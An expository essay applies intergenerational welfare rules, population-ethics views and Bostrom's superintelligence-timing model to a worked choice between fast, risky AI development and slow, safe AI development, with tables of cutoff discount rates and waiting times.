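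Complete rankings that satisfy both conditions do exist, but William Zame and Luc Lauwers showed that nobody can describe one explicitly, as Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, report. The conflict gets worse if a planner also has to be indifferent to rearranging infinitely many generations at once. Zuber and Asheim give this example, adapted from Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel:

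(1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 4/5, …)

(1/4, 1/3, 1/5, 2/3, 1/6, 3/4, …)

Every generation is better off in the first future, but anonymity requires the planner to rank the two futures equally because their lists contain the same numbers in a different order. Economists are still working out how much of the Pareto condition is compatible with anonymity, most recently in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026).

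None of this is a problem if extinction is likely enough to make the expected number of people finite, as Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern assume. But the planner still has to choose weights, and that choice can determine how fast to develop AI.

### A choice between fast and slow AI

Suppose that every generation is the same size and has a wellbeing of 6. Fast AI raises this to 8 from the next generation on, but with a 10 percent chance that there is no next generation. Slow AI is safe and raises wellbeing to 8 from the third generation after ours. (With Jones's value of life and η = 1, going from 6 to 8 takes a 7.4-fold rise in consumption.)

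| | Ours | Next | Second after ours | Third and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI, humanity survives (90 percent) | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fast AI, extinction (10 percent) | 6 | none | none | none |
| Slow AI | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

A discounted utilitarian scores a missing generation as 0, so each generation after ours has an expected wellbeing of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 under fast AI. If generations are 25 years apart, each one gets D = e^(-25ρ) times the weight of the one before. The weights 1, D, D² and so on add up to 1/(1 − D), and dividing by that total turns the sum into a weighted average. Our generation then has a share 1 − D of the weight, and the first three generations together have a share 1 − D³. So

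fast AI = 6(1 − D) + 7.2D = 6 + 1.2D,

slow AI = 6(1 − D³) + 8D³ = 6 + 2D³.

A planner chooses fast AI if 1.2D is greater than 2D³, which means D² is below 0.6. Since D² is e^(-50ρ), ρ has to be above −ln(0.6)/50, or 1.02 percent a year. A planner with Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5 percent chooses fast AI, and one with Stern's 0.1 percent chooses slow AI. If there is also a background hazard that neither choice changes, its annual rate is added to ρ, and the sum has to be above 1.02 percent.

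### Adding up without discounting

The most direct alternative is to set ρ to zero and apply the overtaking rule to the running totals, u₀ + u₁ + … + u_T, as T grows. This is appealing because it counts everyone's wellbeing equally, whenever they live.

Compared with slow AI, fast AI raises expected wellbeing by 1.2 in each of the next two generations and lowers it by 0.8 in every generation after that. Its cumulative lead peaks at 2.4, falls to zero by the fifth generation after ours, and becomes a growing deficit from the sixth, so the planner chooses slow AI.

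The planner would choose slow AI if fast AI carried any extinction risk above zero, for any finite delay. Suppose fast AI carried a one-in-a-million risk and slow AI took a thousand generations to arrive. The planner would still choose slow AI, even though it would take about 250 million generations, or six billion years, to overtake fast AI. The Sun will have made the Earth uninhabitable long before then.

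The overtaking rule ranks futures whose outcomes are known, so it must be extended to handle risk. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that no numerical score reproduces the overtaking ranking, so there is no score to average over the possible outcomes. The calculation above avoids this problem by averaging each generation's wellbeing across outcomes before applying the rule. If the outcomes are compared separately, fast AI has a 90 percent chance of coming out ahead by 4 units and a 10 percent chance of falling behind without limit, and the rule doesn't determine how to weigh these possibilities against each other.

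Arrow and Dasgupta's worry about excessive saving applies here too. Zuber and Asheim cite calculations by James Mirrlees in which people today should save up to half their net income. A higher η again lowers the required saving, and the choice of utility function can change the answer even more. Asheim and Buchholz, in *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, show for three kinds of economy that any efficient path on which consumption never falls is the best one under some utility function. That doesn't help the case for fast AI in this example, because slow AI eventually brings the same standard of living without the risk.

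Of the alternatives to discounting, adding up future value without pure time preference has the clearest record of use in work on extinction. Bostrom's argument for accepting millions of years of delay and Thorstad's reply to people who give safety astronomical value both use this method.

### Priority for the worst-off

John Rawls objected that utilitarianism can ask poor generations to make heavy sacrifices for later ones that are far better off. His own theory of justice judges a society by how its worst-off members fare. Rawls didn't extend that principle to saving for later generations, but Robert Solow did in 1974. The resulting rule, maximin, ranks futures by

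W = the lowest u_t of any generation.

In the example, the answer depends on how the planner counts the generations that would be missing after an extinction. If only people who exist count, the lowest wellbeing is 6 in every outcome, so the planner is indifferent between fast and slow AI. If missing generations count as living at 0, the lowest wellbeing after an extinction is 0, so the planner chooses slow AI even if the risk is one in a million.

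A common refinement, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off generation, then the third, and so on. If the planner first averages each generation's wellbeing over the two outcomes, fast AI gives 6, 7.2, 7.2 and so on, while slow AI gives 6, 6, 6 and then 8. The second-worst-off generation has 7.2 under fast AI and 6 under slow AI, so fast AI ranks higher. This holds for any extinction risk below 25 percent, the level at which the later generations' average under fast AI falls to 6 (0.75 × 8). So two planners who agree about helping the worst-off can disagree about whether to accept an extinction risk of almost 25 percent.

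The usual objection to these rules is that they can prevent growth. Asheim and Mitra (2008), in *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth*, note that leximin allows no trade-off between generations, so a society that starts poor may stay poor. These rules can also prevent sacrifices for safety. If slow AI required our generation to drop from 6 to 5.9, a maximin planner who counts only existing people would refuse, however much later generations stood to lose.

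Prioritarianism is less extreme. It gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, but some weight to everyone's gains:

W = φ(u₀) + φ(u₁) + φ(u₂) + …,

where φ rises with wellbeing but gets flatter. Take the square root as an example. Losing a generation at 8 costs √8 = 2.83, and leaving it at 6 instead costs √8 − √6 = 0.38. Extinction is then 7.5 times as bad for each generation as the delay, compared with four times for a utilitarian. Without discounting, slow AI overtakes by the third generation after ours. With discounting, fast AI wins only if ρ is above 2.7 percent a year.

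These figures come from applying φ to each outcome and then averaging. A planner who averages first applies the square root to the expected wellbeing of 7.2 and gets a cutoff for ρ of 0.97 percent. The results differ so much because φ makes the first few units of wellbeing the most valuable, and a missing generation, scored at 0, lacks even those. A prioritarian who doesn't think of missing people as badly off needs a different way to count them. When the future is certain, φ is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary utility function with a higher η, since both reduce the value of extra goods for the rich.

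### Discounting by rank

Zuber and Asheim keep the declining weights of discounted utilitarianism but assign them by wellbeing instead of date. They line up the generations from worst-off to best-off and calculate

W = (1 − D)(u₍₁₎ + D·u₍₂₎ + D²·u₍₃₎ + …),

where u₍₁₎ is the wellbeing of the worst-off generation, u₍₂₎ is that of the next, and so on. Changing the order in which generations live has no effect on W, so this rank-discounted utilitarianism treats them equally. It also protects poor generations from having to make large sacrifices for rich ones.

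The rule avoids the impossibility results by giving up strong Pareto in some cases. If infinitely many generations live at level 0 and one lives at level 1, the better-off generation has infinitely many below it, so it never gets a place in the ranking. Zuber and Asheim's extended formula therefore gives this future the same score as one in which everyone lives at 0. Strong Pareto still holds among futures whose generations can all be ranked from worst off to best off.

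If fast AI were safe, it would score 6 + 2D, which is higher than slow AI's 6 + 2D³ for any D. With the 10 percent risk, the better choice depends on how the planner extends the rule. The table expresses D as a yearly rank rate, k, where D = e^(-25k).

| How the planner treats risk and missing generations | Score of fast AI | Fast AI wins if k is |
|---|---|---|
| Averages each generation's wellbeing first, with 0 for a missing one | 6 + 1.2D | above 1.0 percent |
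| Ranks the generations in each outcome, with missing ones at 0 | 5.4 + 1.8D | between 1.6 and 3.6 percent |
| Ranks only generations that exist and takes their weighted average | 6 + 1.8D | above 0.2 percent |

If the ranking includes the generations missing after extinction, each with a wellbeing of 0, our own generation ranks after all of them and no longer counts. The extinction outcome then scores 0, even though our wellbeing is 6. At a high rank rate, the planner cares almost only about the worst-off, so the 0 rules out fast AI. At a low rate, she cares about the many later generations, who do better under slow AI. She chooses fast AI only at intermediate rates.

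Published work covers some of these decisions. Asheim and Zuber extend the rule to populations of different sizes by subtracting a critical level from the wellbeing of everyone who exists, so that an extra person improves a future only if she lives above that level. If the critical level is 0 and the planner averages the scores of the two outcomes, fast AI scores higher when the rank rate is above 1.0 percent, the same cutoff as under ordinary discounting. A critical level of 2 lowers the cutoff to 0.7 percent, because losing a generation with wellbeing 8 then counts as a loss of 6 instead of 8. *Probability adjusted rank-discounted utilitarianism* (Asheim and Zuber, 2014) covers risk and population size together and is intended for climate policy.

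Rank discounting can also lead a planner to change her mind. Suppose our generation lives at level 7 and two later ones live at levels 6 and 8. While we are included in the ranking, the generation at 8 is two places behind the one at 6 and gets D² times its weight. If a later planner leaves us out because we are dead, the generation at 8 is one place behind and gets D times the weight, so she may drop a plan that we thought best. Zuber and Asheim accept that their rule can be inconsistent over time, though they find that this causes no problems in the two growth models to which they apply it.

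### If AI makes later generations rich

Zuber and Asheim also derive a consumption discount rate from their rule. For steadily growing consumption it is

r = k + ηg,

which is the Ramsey rule with the rank rate in place of ρ. With k = 1.5 percent, η = 2 and growth of 2 percent, r is Nordhaus's 5.5 percent. But if consumption falls by 1 percent a year, later generations are the poorer ones, the sign of k changes, and r becomes −1.5 − 2 = −3.5 percent. The planner then values an extra unit of goods in 50 years almost six times as much as one today. For climate change, Zuber and Asheim conclude that an inequality-averse society should act gradually, as Nordhaus recommended, if its descendants will be richer anyway, and strongly if they will be poorer.

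Rank rules, prioritarianism and maximin all favour whoever has less, but they differ in how much it matters that AI makes people very rich. In a rank rule, only the order counts, so a generation that is 1 percent richer than ours loses as much rank weight as one that is a hundred times richer. The size of the gap still matters through the ηg term, which reduces the value of extra goods for the very rich. Prioritarianism also gives less weight to extra wellbeing the better off a generation is. With the square root, an extra unit of wellbeing at 8 counts for 13 percent less than one at 6. Maximin gives richer generations no weight at all.

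Under all three rules, a planner therefore has little reason to rush AI for the sake of people who will be rich anyway. There is more reason to rush it for the next two generations, who will be only as rich as we are if AI develops slowly.

How these rules treat extinction depends heavily on whether people who never exist because of it are included in the ranking at 0. If they are, the same future people rank as the best-off when AI succeeds and the worst-off when it kills everyone. Anyone who discounts them because they are expected to be rich has to explain why that reason still applies in the outcome where they get nothing.

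The argument from wealth also holds only if nearly everyone in later generations is richer. Zuber and Asheim give each generation a single level of consumption. If AI enriched its owners and left billions of people poorer than people are today, a planner who ranked individuals instead of generations would give those billions some of the largest weights.

### Ignoring the present when it is better off

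Asheim and Mitra start from a failure of discounted utilitarianism in an economy that runs on capital and an exhaustible resource such as oil. Any positive discount rate, however small, makes the best path one on which consumption eventually falls towards zero, even when the economy could keep it constant forever. Their sustainable discounted utilitarianism changes the usual sum in one respect. Let W_t be the value of the future from generation t on. Then

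W_t = (1 − D)u_t + D·W_(t+1) if u_t is no higher than W_(t+1),

W_t = W_(t+1) if u_t is higher.

Under one rule, a generation counts only if it is no better off than the future that follows it. When wellbeing never falls from one generation to the next, this rule gives the same result as ordinary discounting.

In the example, wellbeing falls only if fast AI causes extinction and the planner scores the missing generations at 0. Our wellbeing of 6 is then higher than the 0 that follows, so the rule leaves our generation out of the sum and the outcome scores 0, as it does under rank discounting. The whole table above applies here, with ρ in place of k. Asheim and Mitra don't say which row to use, because they assume that every generation is certain to exist.

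Under the rule, a poor economy where capital is productive keeps growing, and a rich one holds consumption constant. Growth stops when the return on extra capital falls to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 2 percent, an economy that earns 4 percent on extra capital grows, while one that earns 1 percent holds consumption constant. AI that raised the return to 10 percent would restart growth, so concern for sustainability in this sense is no reason to hold back a safe AI.

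The rule's weakness is that W can stay the same when one generation loses and no other gains. If our generation lived at 10 and all later ones at 8, cutting ours to 8.1 would leave W unchanged. A planner following the rule could therefore impose large losses on a rich present generation to make later ones only slightly better off.

### Giving the long run its own weight

Chichilnisky objects that discounted utilitarianism lets the present dictate, meaning that whenever the planner prefers one policy to another, there is some date after which nothing that happens can reverse that preference. At ρ = 1.5 percent, the planner would still choose fast AI if it also guaranteed that humanity would end before the tenth generation after ours, because fast AI would score 6.655 and slow AI 6.649.

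Chichilnisky, in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, therefore proposes two conditions. Neither the present nor the far future may settle every comparison on its own. The continuous rules that satisfy them, and that respond to every generation's gains, add a separate term for the long run. With exponential discounting and a weight w on the long run, such a rule is

W = (1 − w)(1 − D)(u₀ + D·u₁ + D²·u₂ + …) + w·u_∞,

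where u_∞ is the level at which wellbeing eventually settles. (If it never settles, the planner needs a more abstract way to define that term.)

Slow AI settles at 8. Fast AI settles at 8 with a 90 percent chance and at 0 otherwise, which averages 7.2. At Nordhaus's ρ, fast AI scores 0.18 higher on the discounted part and 0.8 lower on the long-run part, so slow AI scores higher overall if w, the weight on the long-run part, is above 18 percent. If w is above 31 percent, slow AI scores higher at any ρ. The planner again has to decide that averaging is the right way to deal with the risk.

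In *Avoiding Extinction*, Chichilnisky argues that the weight on the long run doesn't have to be arbitrary. A planner can use ordinary discounting but require that, in the long run, a resource or species stay above the level at which it dies out. Meeting that requirement lowers discounted wellbeing, and the further loss from tightening it slightly gives the weight. The proof is less convincing than the idea, since it treats the infinite future as if it were a finite list with the long run as its last entry. A hard requirement also doesn't settle whether a policy with a 10 percent chance of breaking it is acceptable.

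This application covers the extinction of species and resources that people use up, and it assumes that the outcome is certain. Chichilnisky (2018), in *Climate Policy Without Intertemporal Dictatorship*, compares her rule with classical utilitarianism in Nordhaus's DICE model. Neither these papers nor those on rank-discounted and sustainable discounted utilitarianism model a choice about AI, so applying their rules to fast and slow AI extends them in ways that their authors might not accept.

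Chichilnisky's criterion may also leave the planner with no best policy. *Sustainable Exploitation of a Natural Resource* points out that no path maximises the criterion when the resource is renewable and the discount factor is constant. Suppose people can overfish now and switch to sustainable fishing later, after which the stock eventually recovers fully. Delaying the switch by another year makes the present better off and leaves the long run unchanged, so another delay always seems worthwhile, but never switching ruins the long run. With AI, putting off safety would usually increase the risk of extinction, which gives the planner a reason to stop delaying.

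If the background hazard never falls, extinction is eventually certain, so the expected long-run level is zero under both fast and slow AI. The long-run term then can't affect the choice between them, and the planner must rely on ordinary discounting.

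## Whether people who may never be born count

In the choice between fast and slow AI, several answers depended on whether we count each generation that extinction would prevent as a loss of 8 or as no loss. The rate ρ can't settle this, because it only reduces a loss according to how late it comes, and a loss of zero stays zero at any rate.

Derek Parfit raised the question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is larger than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the second prevents future generations from being born. Someone who gives no weight to future people has to disagree, since the second war kills only another 1 percent of today's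 population.

### Four ways of counting people

The total view adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives:

W = u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …

The best argument for counting people who may never be born draws on a judgment about bad lives. Nearly everyone accepts that the suffering in a wretched life is a reason not to create it, so the happiness in a good life should be a reason to create it. But this implies that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh any number of excellent ones, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 8 each have a total wellbeing of 80 billion, while 8.1 trillion people with a wellbeing of 0.01 each have a total of 81 billion.

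The average view avoids it by dividing by the number of people, N:

W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)/N.

Vickrey and Harsanyi's thought experiment supports average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare. But the value of a new life then depends on people it will never affect. Parfit objected that whether to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. And if everyone lived in agony at −10, adding people at −9 would count as an improvement because it would raise the average.

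Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, in *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory, Welfare Economics, and Ethics* (2005), defend critical-level utilitarianism, which uses the same kind of critical level as Asheim and Zuber, here written u*, but doesn't weight people by rank:

W = (u₁ − u*) + (u₂ − u*) + (u₃ − u*) + …

With u* = 1, the 8.1 trillion people at 0.01 add up to about −8 trillion, so they no longer outweigh the ten billion. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius pointed out that a planner who had to choose might then add people in agony rather than people whose lives are worth living. Adding a million people at 0.5, whose lives are worth living, lowers W by 500,000, while adding 10,000 people in agony at −10 lowers it by only 110,000.

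Jan Narveson rejected all sums of this kind, arguing in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) that we have a duty to make people happy but not to produce more happy people. On a strict person-affecting view, W includes only the wellbeing of people who are alive today or who will exist whatever we choose. The strongest argument for this view is that someone who never exists misses nothing and has no complaint.

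The best-known difficulty for the person-affecting view is Parfit's non-identity problem. A policy that changes the speed of AI development also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who exists. If slow AI leaves people in 2150 poorer, they can't say that fast AI would have been better for them, because under fast AI other people would have been born instead. A strict person-affecting planner therefore can't object to a policy that makes later generations' lives a little worse, as long as those lives remain worth living.

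Wide person-affecting views compare the people who would live in 2150 under one policy with those who would live then under the other, even if they are different people. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), Elliott Thornley argues against both wide and narrow versions. He says narrow views give at least one of three implausible verdicts in a case he constructs, and wide views face problems when the same choice is made in two steps.

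John Broome argued against the underlying intuition that adding a person is neutral. If adding someone with a wellbeing of 6 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same person with a wellbeing of 8, then the two lives are equally good, which is false. A defender can reply that adding a person is neither better, worse nor equally good. But Broome argued in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that a policy that harms living people may then no longer count as worse if it also adds new people. He concluded that there is a single neutral level of wellbeing, as critical-level views hold.

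### Applying the views to fast and slow AI

Fast AI raises wellbeing from 6 to 8 two generations sooner than slow AI, but carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. Suppose there is no discounting and humanity would otherwise last G more generations. On the total view, slow AI is then better if G is above 5, which matches the running totals in the previous section.

| View | Choice |
|---|---|
| Total | Slow AI if humanity would last more than 5 further generations |
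| Critical level of 4 | Slow AI if more than 10 |
| Average, from our generation on | Slow AI if more than 20 |
| Strict person-affecting | Indifferent |
| Wide person-affecting | Fast AI |

A critical level of 4 halves the loss from a missing generation, and a level of 8 would remove it. On the average view, extinction leaves average welfare at our own 6, not much below 8, so the future must be longer for the 10 percent risk to outweigh the delay.

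The strict planner is indifferent because our generation lives at 6 in every outcome. The wide planner counts a 90 percent chance that two generations gain 2 each, and counts no loss if they never exist. She would choose fast AI at any extinction risk short of certainty.

The example understates the harm to people alive today, since a real catastrophe would kill them. If a catastrophe halved our generation's wellbeing, a 10 percent risk of one would lower our wellbeing by 0.3 on average. The strict planner would then choose slow AI, unless success also raised our wellbeing by more than about 0.33.

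### Why a high ρ is a poor substitute

A high ρ is a poor way to express concern only for living people, because the discount depends on when wellbeing occurs, not on whether the person is alive today. At 3 percent, a living child's wellbeing 70 years from now counts for 12 percent, while the wellbeing of a person born next year counts for 97 percent in her first year. A strict person-affecting view would give the child's wellbeing a weight of 100 percent and the unborn person's a weight of zero.

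If population is constant and everyone lives for 80 years, people who aren't born yet still receive 38 percent of the total weight when ρ is 3 percent a year. Reducing their share to 1 percent requires a ρ of about 125 percent a year, and at that rate a living person's wellbeing next year counts only 29 percent as much as their wellbeing today.

Adding living people's death rate to ρ comes closer to counting only the living. *The Paradox of Doom* does this for someone who cares only about her own life. But AI might change the death rate, and a planner who fixed it in advance would miss the main thing living people could gain from AI, which is longer lives.

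### Bostrom's model for people alive today

Nick Bostrom's earlier work on astronomical waste gave full weight to everyone who might ever live. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead counts only existing people and leaves later generations to future work. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, either kills everyone at launch or lowers the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it raises their life expectancy if

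(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

where p is the risk that everyone dies. That holds for any p below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

With discounting, the cutoff in the same model is

1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after. It falls to 61 percent at ρ = 1.5 percent, 44 percent at 3 percent and 32 percent at 5 percent. Impatience makes these people more cautious, because the danger is immediate and most of the extra years are centuries away.

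Bostrom also lets them wait while safety research lowers the risk. The next table gives the best waiting time, in years, when the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The last column, which is not from Bostrom, uses the same risk for a planner who counts everyone and expects births to keep population constant before and after launch.

| ρ | Living people, longer lives | Living people, longer lives that are twice as good | Everyone, lives twice as good |
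|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 9.4 | 9.1 | 44 |
| 1.5 percent | 10.4 | 7.7 | 20 |
| 3 percent | 11.3 | 6.7 | 14 |
| 5 percent | 12.5 | 5.7 | 11 |

A higher ρ lengthens the wait if AI only extends life, but shortens it if AI also makes life twice as good, because impatient people want the better years soon. Bostrom notes this reversal. Counting everyone roughly doubles the wait at a ρ of 5 percent and multiplies it by almost five at 0.1 percent.

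If a planner counts only people alive today, each year of waiting means that 2.5 percent of them die before they can benefit, and newborns don't make up for those deaths. A planner who counts everyone loses only a year of better life. If lives were no better after launch, she would have no reason to launch unless something else threatened humanity. Binder (2021) included such background dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and found that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole. He added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

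Bostrom's other variations change the dates but not the pattern. If extra years matter less to someone who already expects many, the 6.7-year wait lengthens to 8.4 years. Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens waits, because the old and the sick have the least time left. For many inputs, he favours moving quickly to a system that could be launched, then pausing for months or a few years, when researchers can test the system itself. He doesn't claim that any policy follows from the models alone.

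### Replies to Bostrom

The high cutoffs come mostly from the 1,400 years and from leaving out everyone else. In the forum thread under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that living people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The statistician Olle Häggström similarly objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the analysis leaves out his own concern for future generations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks a launch should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

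Bostrom answered that people care about their parents as well as their children, and that parents have less time to wait. That is a fair reply about living relatives, but it doesn't address the wish that humanity should continue. Even a weak wish of this kind can delay the best launch date by years. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the undiscounted model with a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year. For people alive today, the best launch date is after 8 months. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, it moves to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 to 6 percent. They would still expect to live for another 1,008 years.

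It isn't clear how strong that wish is. Another participant cited *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a survey by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber. Most respondents did not find extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves some survivors, but more of them did when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. Bostrom argued that governments, too, behave more as if they served existing citizens than all possible people. His critics pointed to rules on nuclear waste and the climate that cover effects decades or centuries ahead. Both can be right, since governments can give future people less weight than the living and still give them some.

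A harder objection is that every generation could reason the same way. If ten generations in a row each accepted a 20 percent risk of extinction for their own benefit, humanity would have an 11 percent chance of surviving all ten risks. Each gamble might look good to the people making it because they would not count the losses of later generations.

### Deciding without knowing which view is right

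Bostrom doesn't present the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and few people can be certain of any of the four views. A planner can handle this doubt by weighting each view by their confidence in it and choosing the policy with the highest average score. A planner with 30 percent confidence in the total view and 70 percent in a person-affecting one would count a missing generation as a loss of 2.4 instead of the total view's 8.

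The table applies this to fast and slow AI for a planner undecided between the total view and the wide person-affecting view. We assume an endless future, generations 25 years apart, and the same ρ and units of wellbeing for both views.

| ρ | Confidence in the total view needed to choose slow AI |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 11 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 53 percent |
| 1 percent | 98 percent |

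At ρ = 0, any confidence above zero is enough. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord found in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017) that, when populations are large, this method tends to follow the total view or a critical-level view even if the planner thinks them unlikely. Some people take that as a good reason to prioritize preventing extinction. Others see a defect in the method, because the view with the largest numbers wins almost regardless of how plausible it is.

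The result also depends on using the same units for both views, and there is no agreed way to compare them. If the planner instead rescales the views so that the choice matters equally on each, she follows the view she finds more likely. For any ρ below 1.02 percent, she then chooses slow AI only if she has more than 50 percent confidence in the total view.

In Bostrom and Ord's moral parliament, each moral view gets delegates in proportion to its plausibility, and the delegates bargain. In the thread, Bostrom described the person-affecting view as one possible caucus. Bargaining makes little difference when fast and slow AI are the only options, but it can help when there are others. Person-affecting delegates care most about curing disease soon, and total-view delegates care most about avoiding extinction. They could agree to speed up medical AI while holding back the systems most likely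 to kill everyone. Even a small group of total-view delegates could then get a lower extinction risk by giving way on medicine, where delay matters less to them.
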